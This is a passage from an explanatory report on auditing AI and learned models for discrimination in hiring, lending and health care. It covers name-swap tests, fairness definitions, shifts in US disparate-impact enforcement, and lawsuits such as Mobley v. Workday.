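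Real lending systems can resemble model A. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* reports that automated mortgage underwriting systems approve minority applicants less often than white applicants, even though the systems never receive an applicant's race. Minority applicants in its data tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to what they had. Swapping applicants' names couldn't change such a system's decisions, because it doesn't read names.

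A gap in a name-swap test is closer to evidence of disparate treatment than of disparate impact, though the plaintiff would generally still have to prove intent. In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff would first have to show a disparity among real applicants. The test result could then help, because an employer would struggle to argue that responding to a name is necessary for the business, and the same model with the names removed is an obvious alternative. But removing the names might not reduce the disparity much.

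The size of the gap also depends on which applications the auditor uses. If every profile is clearly strong or clearly weak, changing the name will not change the result. In the 2024 mortgage experiment, the approval gap was more than 50% larger for applicants with low credit scores than for those with average scores. A lender with many borderline applicants could therefore see a larger gap than an auditor who tested stronger applications.

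The name tests described here didn't cover disability, which names don't indicate. First names give some indication of age, but the tests didn't use them to signal it. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against older workers, as well as Black applicants and women.

### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

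Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that a vendor can't certify a model as fair for every task at once under the standard definitions of fairness. A vendor might want such a certification if the model's bias changes with the task.

Sex, religion and national origin appear throughout the ordinary text on which developers train language models, and deleting every trace of them would damage the text. This makes it hard to meet one definition of fairness, which requires that a model never receive protected traits.

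Under another definition, groups must have equal selection rates or equal error rates. These rates can be calculated only for a particular population and decision. A lender in one county can calculate them for its applicants, but nobody can list the population of a model that also edits emails and answers medical questions. A model that meets the definition in one place can fail to meet it in another with a different mix of people.

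Removing information about a trait from the representation causes problems when one task should ignore the trait and another needs it. A lender shouldn't consider whether an applicant is pregnant, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is. If a developer removed information about every trait that any customer might have to ignore, the model would be of little use to anyone.

Anthis and colleagues also point out that models that are fair separately can be unfair when combined. If one fair model picks a shortlist and another fair model ranks it, the result can be unfair because the second model judges a different group of people from the one its developer tested it on. Morla and colleagues cite a simulation of credit scoring in which several agents together produced a bias that nobody could trace to any one of them.

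Anthis and colleagues argue convincingly against a vendor's general certificate of fairness. The audits support their argument, since even a single small model favored Black applicants in one task and penalized Black neighborhoods in another. But the word "impossibility" in their title is a little strong. They didn't derive their argument mathematically, some of their objections concern practical difficulty more than logic, and they allow that someone may devise a definition of fairness that suits general-purpose models.

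The argument is much weaker against an audit of one fixed use, which is what Anthis and colleagues recommend. An employer that screens nurses knows the population, the decision and the traits the law protects. It can fix the model version, prompt, format and cutoff, then test that combination. It can calculate the adverse impact ratio from its records of real applicants, if it knows or can estimate their groups. It can also swap the names on a sample of those applications to see whether the model responds to names.

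The number of pairs determines how small a gap the name-swap test can detect. For small gaps, the margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(share of pairs with different answers / number of pairs)

With GPT-3.5-turbo, 5.8% of the 24,024 pairs got different answers, which gives a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points. An employer that tested 100 pairs of the same kind would have a margin of 4.7 points, larger than any racial gap in the fourteen-model audit. It would need about 2,200 pairs to reduce the margin to one point. A small audit may therefore find no gap even when one exists.

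The employer should also choose its measures before it sees the results, because with enough measures either an employer or a plaintiff could find one that supports its case. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested a résumé ranker that compares representations of candidates and jobs. It used 100 synthetic candidates and nine measures. Changing cues to traits such as sex, age or disability hardly affected scores or shortlists, but some measures of rank order gave borderline results, including one for the neutral résumés, which contained no such cues.

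An audit result applies only to the model version tested. An employer that moved from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini and then to GPT-5.4-mini would have gone from favoring white names by 2.12 points to favoring Black names by 0.61 points, and then to no significant gap. It would have needed to repeat the audit after each change to detect this.

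## Who can require an audit, and what can they see?

An employer can audit its own hiring model whenever it likes, but a rejected applicant or a government agency needs a law that compels the employer to run the audit or hand over the records. Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate-impact enforcement, so most of the pressure on employers to audit or disclose now comes from private lawsuits and the states.

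### The federal retreat

On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." The order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws that include such liability, and to reassess pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that rely on it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The administration justified the order by saying that the doctrine requires race-oriented policies to rebalance outcomes. In *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights responded that the administration misunderstands the law, and objected that agencies would now ask courts to lift orders those agencies had already won.

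An executive order can redirect the agencies that enforce a statute, even though it can't amend the statute itself. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending disparate-impact charges. The workers who had filed them could still sue, but without the agency's investigators or subpoena power.

The CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B effective July 21, 2026, and described the change as clarifying the obligations that the statute imposes. Venable notes that the CFPB had already told Congress its examiners no longer used disparate impact and were looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Examiners are unlikely to find much such evidence in a learned model, because nobody chose its features.

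The change matters most for credit cards, personal loans, many auto loans and some small-business credit, which the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover, as the Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out. This would include an American bank that used a model like Nubank's to set card limits. Lenders told researchers that they tested their models mainly because of bank examiners, so testing may decline first for these kinds of credit.

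On May 27, 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two companies sued to overturn the rule. They contend that the CFPB exceeded its authority, according to the Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance says the rule reverses 50 years of protections. The Consumer Finance Monitor also reports that one of the companies, BLDS, supplies statistical analysis to financial institutions and the other, SolasAI, develops software. Both companies could lose business if lenders test less.

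In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its three-step rule for disparate-impact claims in housing and leaving the subject to the courts. Borrowers and tenants could still bring these claims without the rule, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows them. But they would have to look to court decisions to learn who must prove what.

### The Justice Department's reading of Title VII

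On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, told the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The Office's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that because nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, an employer that fears liability will choose requirements with their racial results in mind. The Office considers this intentional discrimination. The Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race, and the Office argues that it also bars the government from pressuring employers to do so.

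The Office reads the statute narrowly to avoid striking it down. Under this reading, a disparity creates liability only when it indicates a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The Office takes this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court interpreted part of the Voting Rights Act similarly.

Each step of a disparate-impact case would then favor the employer. The plaintiff's complaint would have to allege facts showing that a specific practice caused the disparity. The employer would need to show only that the practice was a rational way to serve a valid purpose. Any alternative the plaintiff proposed would have to work equally well, including on cost, and the employer would win if it was "reasonably debatable" whether it did.

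Duke Power would probably win under this standard. The Office lists high school graduation requirements and aptitude tests among the practices it presumes to be job-related, and those were the two requirements the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs*. The Office answers that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, given the company's history of segregation and the timing of the new test, but the Court's ruling did not depend on intent.

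The Office also has weak legal support for requiring the alternative to match the employer's practice on cost. It cites *Wards Cove*, but in 1991 Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision. The Office can reply that *Wards Cove* quoted a 1988 opinion, which predates the cutoff, but only a plurality of the justices joined that opinion.

If courts accepted this reading, an employer with a learned model would have little to explain. Any model that predicted performance better than chance would be a rational way to choose workers. The Zootopia police department could keep the model that hired carnivores, because carnivores had higher average ratings. A plaintiff who proposed an alternative model that was 1% less accurate would lose, since the alternative's effectiveness would at least be debatable.

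The opinion would also make it hard for a company to choose between two equally accurate models if one produced less disparity. The Office says that even a race-neutral choice is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, so choosing the model with less disparity for that reason would be unlawful. But the Office also treats refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparity as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. The company could try to avoid both problems by choosing for another reason, such as running costs. It would be safer still if it had never measured the disparity, and a law against discrimination should not discourage that measurement.

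The Office objects to measurement itself. An employer has to compare groups to find out whether the Uniform Guidelines require it to validate a practice, so the Office says the Guidelines inject race into nearly every employment decision. The Office also objects to the Guidelines' complexity, since an employer that validates a test against job performance has to document 34 "essential" items.

Burrows defends the question behind those requirements, which is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. She warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Presuming that such a system is job-related would free the employer from looking for those reasons.

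The opinion doesn't change Title VII or stop private plaintiffs from suing, as Zheliabovskii notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026), and courts don't have to follow it. It also leaves age discrimination aside. In 2005, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims about age under a separate statute. The Office accepts that these claims raise fewer constitutional problems because the Constitution restricts classifications by age less strictly than those by race.

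### Guidelines and group records

The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines in two parts, and the part on how to validate a test is further along. The agency's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The EEOC had sent the rescission to the White House for review by October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but it does not appear to have issued the final rule by early December. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, says it has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, citing the Justice Department's opinion.

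This part of the Guidelines never had the force of a statute, because Title VII lets the EEOC make binding rules only about procedure, records and reporting (EEOC, 2026). But courts have long accepted the Guidelines' methods as proof of business necessity, and employers have relied on them as a safe harbor. The National Law Review warns that after the rescission, employers will still need to prove business necessity but will have no official method for doing so. Courts may also keep using the same validation principles, so an employer that discards its validation studies could lose its defense.

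The second part matters more to an auditor because it requires employers to keep records that can be used to compare selection rates by race, sex and ethnicity. The EEOC must propose its repeal and consider public comments before repealing it. The White House's regulatory office approved the existing record-keeping through June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. The association advises federal contractors to keep asking applicants for this demographic information.

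The EEOC has also voted to end another data collection, in which large employers have reported the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers by job category each year since 1966. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the commissioners voted 2–1 on December 8, 2026, to drop the requirement. The chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that some companies had used the figures to hire and promote by race and sex, and that the agency can still subpoena data when it investigates. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said that discrimination would become harder to prove.

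These reports helped investigators decide which companies to examine, but nobody could have used them to audit a hiring model, because they counted a company's workers and not the applicants its software rejected. To calculate an adverse impact ratio, an auditor needs the applicants' records, which the employer holds.

### What states require

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that cover jobs, housing and lending and address automated tools. The executive order calls for the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules of this kind, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. Such an override would be hard to establish in employment. Title VII preserves state discrimination laws unless they require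 or permit something that Title VII forbids, so the government would have to persuade a court that disparate-impact liability compels employers to discriminate.

California's employment rules on automated decisions took effect in October 2025. They make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant when an applicant sues, though they don't require employers to test their models. A court can consider how good and how recent the testing was and what the employer did about the results. Employers must also keep the data from their automated systems for four years, so it should still be available if an applicant sues in the third year.

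Massachusetts has imposed testing through enforcement. In July 2025 its attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over claims that its underwriting harmed Black and Hispanic applicants and that it had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing, but agreed to set up fair lending tests and internal controls. The case involved a feature that investigators could name, the average default rate at an applicant's college. If the model had used a learned representation, they would have had to start by examining its decisions.

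Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first enacted, came closer to a general duty. It would have required companies that used AI for important decisions in lending, hiring, housing and other areas to assess the risk of discrimination every year. In 2025, legislators postponed the law to June 30, 2026, and continued to debate whether to narrow it, so the 2024 text may no longer govern. A separate 2021 Colorado law requires insurers, under rules the state issues for each type of insurance, to have a process for determining whether their outside data and algorithms unfairly discriminate.

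New York City has the most direct audit requirement. Since July 2023, it has enforced a law that bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and race or, if the tool produces a score, the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary. Under the city's guidance, auditors may not guess applicants' race from their names and addresses.

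New York's audit works equally well for specified and learned features because it uses only results and group labels. But the audit law sets no passing score and doesn't require a search for alternatives, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool. None of the four states appears to require every company to search for a less discriminatory model before anyone complains. In most places, a company has to defend its failure to find one only after a plaintiff or regulator brings a case.

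### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and got none of them. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, in federal court in California.

Workday replied that it was not Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let his disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Federal discrimination law covers agents, and Mobley alleged that employers had given Workday's software their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. On that reasoning, a vendor that supplied only a spreadsheet would not be an agent. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and rejected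 his argument that Workday was an employment agency.

The plaintiffs suing Workday describe two kinds of tool. One extracts skills from an application, compares them with the job posting and reports how well they match. The other, they say, tracks which candidates an employer favors and adjusts its recommendations accordingly. If an employer had been rejecting older applicants, such a tool could learn to do the same without receiving anyone's age. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

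In May 2025, Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Workday objected that employers used its software in different ways, but she held that the group shared the common question of whether the recommendation system had a disparate impact on older applicants. The plaintiffs have therefore challenged the recommendations themselves and have not had to identify a feature. The June 2026 ruling that Workday must face class-action claims extended the dispute to Black applicants and women. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates.

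The Justice Department's constitutional argument doesn't apply to the age claims. But federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that only employees, not applicants, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute, so a similar case might fail there.

Measuring a disparity across many employers also takes care. Suppose Workday's software recommended applicants for two employers at these rates:

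| | Younger applicants | Recommended | Older applicants | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Employer B | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Both together | 1,000 | 420 (42%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

Each employer has an adverse impact ratio of 1, but the combined ratio is 0.43, because more older people applied to the employer that recommended few people of any age. Combining employers can also hide a disparity. The plaintiffs' expert would need to compare people who applied to the same employer, and preferably for the same job, before averaging the results.

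In discovery, federal rules let each side demand relevant material if the demand is proportionate to the needs of the case. Lin has already told Workday to list the customers that turned on the features of HiredScore, a company Workday bought. The plaintiffs could next ask for scores, employers' settings, earlier bias tests and logs of what recruiters saw. Workday can object that its source code and weights are trade secrets, but courts often respond by limiting who may see such material rather than excluding it. A judge could also order Workday to run a test designed by the plaintiffs' expert, which would keep the weights inside the company.

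Plaintiffs who sue the vendor get direct access to the model, but the employers may hold the records of applicants' ages, the reasons for rejections and the performance of the people they hired. If they sue an employer instead, they can demand its records but may need a separate subpoena to get anything from the vendor, and courts are more protective of companies that are not parties to the lawsuit.

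### *Kistler v. Eightfold*

In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, another hiring-software company, in a California court on a claim that doesn't require them to prove discrimination. They say Eightfold gathered information about applicants and sold employers a score from zero to five for each applicant's likelihood of success, which would make it a consumer reporting agency, the legal category that includes credit bureaus. Eightfold says it uses information that candidates and its customers provide.

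The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people rights over consumer reports about them. An employer must get a person's permission before obtaining a report and must give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. The person can dispute errors. Applicants can use these rights on their own, without group labels, a statistician or evidence of a disparity.

The court would first have to agree that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, which is easier to argue if the company combines information from several sources than if it only processes what an employer sends. Even then, the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not require a reporting agency to disclose "risk scores or predictors" when people ask for their file. The copy of the report that an employer provides before rejecting an applicant might include the score, but the Act doesn't require anyone to explain how a network produced it.

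The right to dispute errors also suits specified features better than learned ones. An applicant can show that a report lists the wrong job or dates, but the only way to show that a learned feature should be 0.4 instead of 0.7 is to find a mistake in the records the network used to calculate it. The case could therefore help applicants correct what goes into a model, but would do little to show whether the model treats groups differently.

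### A duty triggered by the inputs

Federal health rules include a duty that depends on a model's inputs. Under 45 CFR 92.210, which the Department of Health and Human Services adopted in 2024, hospitals and other providers that receive federal money may not discriminate through tools that support decisions about patients. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use "input variables or factors that measure race," color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. Providers had to comply with these two duties from May 1, 2025, though an administration that opposes disparate impact liability may not enforce them vigorously.

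The rule works for a formula with named inputs. One widely used formula for estimating kidney function multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, which could make the patient's kidneys appear healthier and delay treatment. A hospital can find that multiplier by reading the formula, and can switch to a version without it.

An image model has no input variable labeled as race. Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can recognize patients' race in chest X-rays, but the pixels don't measure race in the ordinary sense, so a hospital could reasonably conclude that the duty to identify tools doesn't apply. Someone could argue instead that a direction inside the network that tracks race is one of the "factors" the duty refers to.

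Both readings have problems. The first exempts a model that infers race and uses it, but covers a simple formula that uses race openly. The second could cover nearly every chest X-ray model if the test is whether a probe can recover race. But the rule applies to tools that "employ" such factors, which suggests a test of proxy use rather than proxy capacity. On that reading, a model would be covered if changing the direction that encodes race changed its diagnoses. This interpretation seems the most sensible, but a hospital that buys a finished product usually can't run the test and would have to ask the vendor.

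The general ban on discrimination applies whatever the inputs are. A hospital that learns that an image model misses more disease in Black patients can't dismiss the problem just because the model never received their race. But the hospital has to compare the model's errors between groups to find the problem, and the duty to look for tools doesn't clearly require that comparison for an image model. The algorithm that used the cost of care to measure illness would have raised a similar problem, since it did not use race as an input either.

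### Who can obtain what

An auditor who has a model's decisions and the applicants' group membership can calculate an adverse impact ratio. A name-swap test requires only permission to submit test applications, not group labels for real applicants. To run a probe, the auditor needs representations for people whose groups are known. To test proxy use by editing the representation, the auditor also needs the head and sometimes the weights of the whole network. A full search for alternatives requires training data as well.

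No party usually has all of this:

| | Regulator | Plaintiff | Deployer | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions and scores | In an examination or investigation | Their own result, then others' through discovery | Yes | If it hosts the software |
| Group labels | Mortgage reports, company records or estimates | Through discovery, or estimates | Many employers and mortgage lenders, few other lenders | Only if customers share them |
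| Representations | By demand, where its powers allow | If a court orders it | If the vendor returns them or releases the weights | Yes |
| Weights | By demand, where its powers allow | If a court orders it, probably with restrictions | If the vendor releases them | Yes |
| Training data | By demand, where its powers allow | Perhaps a sample | Its own loans or hires | The data used for pretraining |

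Bank regulators have the best legal access because they routinely examine banks, and the CFPB can also examine many of the banks' suppliers. But federal examiners currently don't look for disparate impact in ordinary consumer credit. State attorneys general are more willing to look for it, and many can demand documents before they sue, although few are likely to have staff who can probe a neural network.

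Plaintiffs need facts about the model to get past the opening stage of a lawsuit, but they can't obtain those facts until they have passed it. Mobley did so by citing a long series of rejections, one of which came at an odd hour. Someone whom a lender rejected once has much less evidence. Plaintiffs who get past this stage could use the scaling-law method of Cen and colleagues to argue for fuller access.

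An employer or lender can solve part of the problem before buying a model by requiring the vendor, in the contract, to return representations, allow name-swap tests and cooperate with an audit. These terms could also help plaintiffs, because a company in a federal lawsuit must produce relevant material within its "control," which may include records it has a contractual right to obtain. Some companies may prefer a weaker contract for that reason. A small employer buying a standard subscription probably can't insist on such terms, though a large bank probably can.

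A vendor could run the most tests but often lacks the group labels. The vendor can give each applicant's representation to the deployer, which adds the labels and trains the probe, or both can send their data to an independent auditor. Either way, somebody has to save the original applications, the prompt, the settings and the exact version of the model. If the vendor has replaced the model by the time a court orders a test, an expert can measure the new model but can't show how the old one treated the plaintiff.
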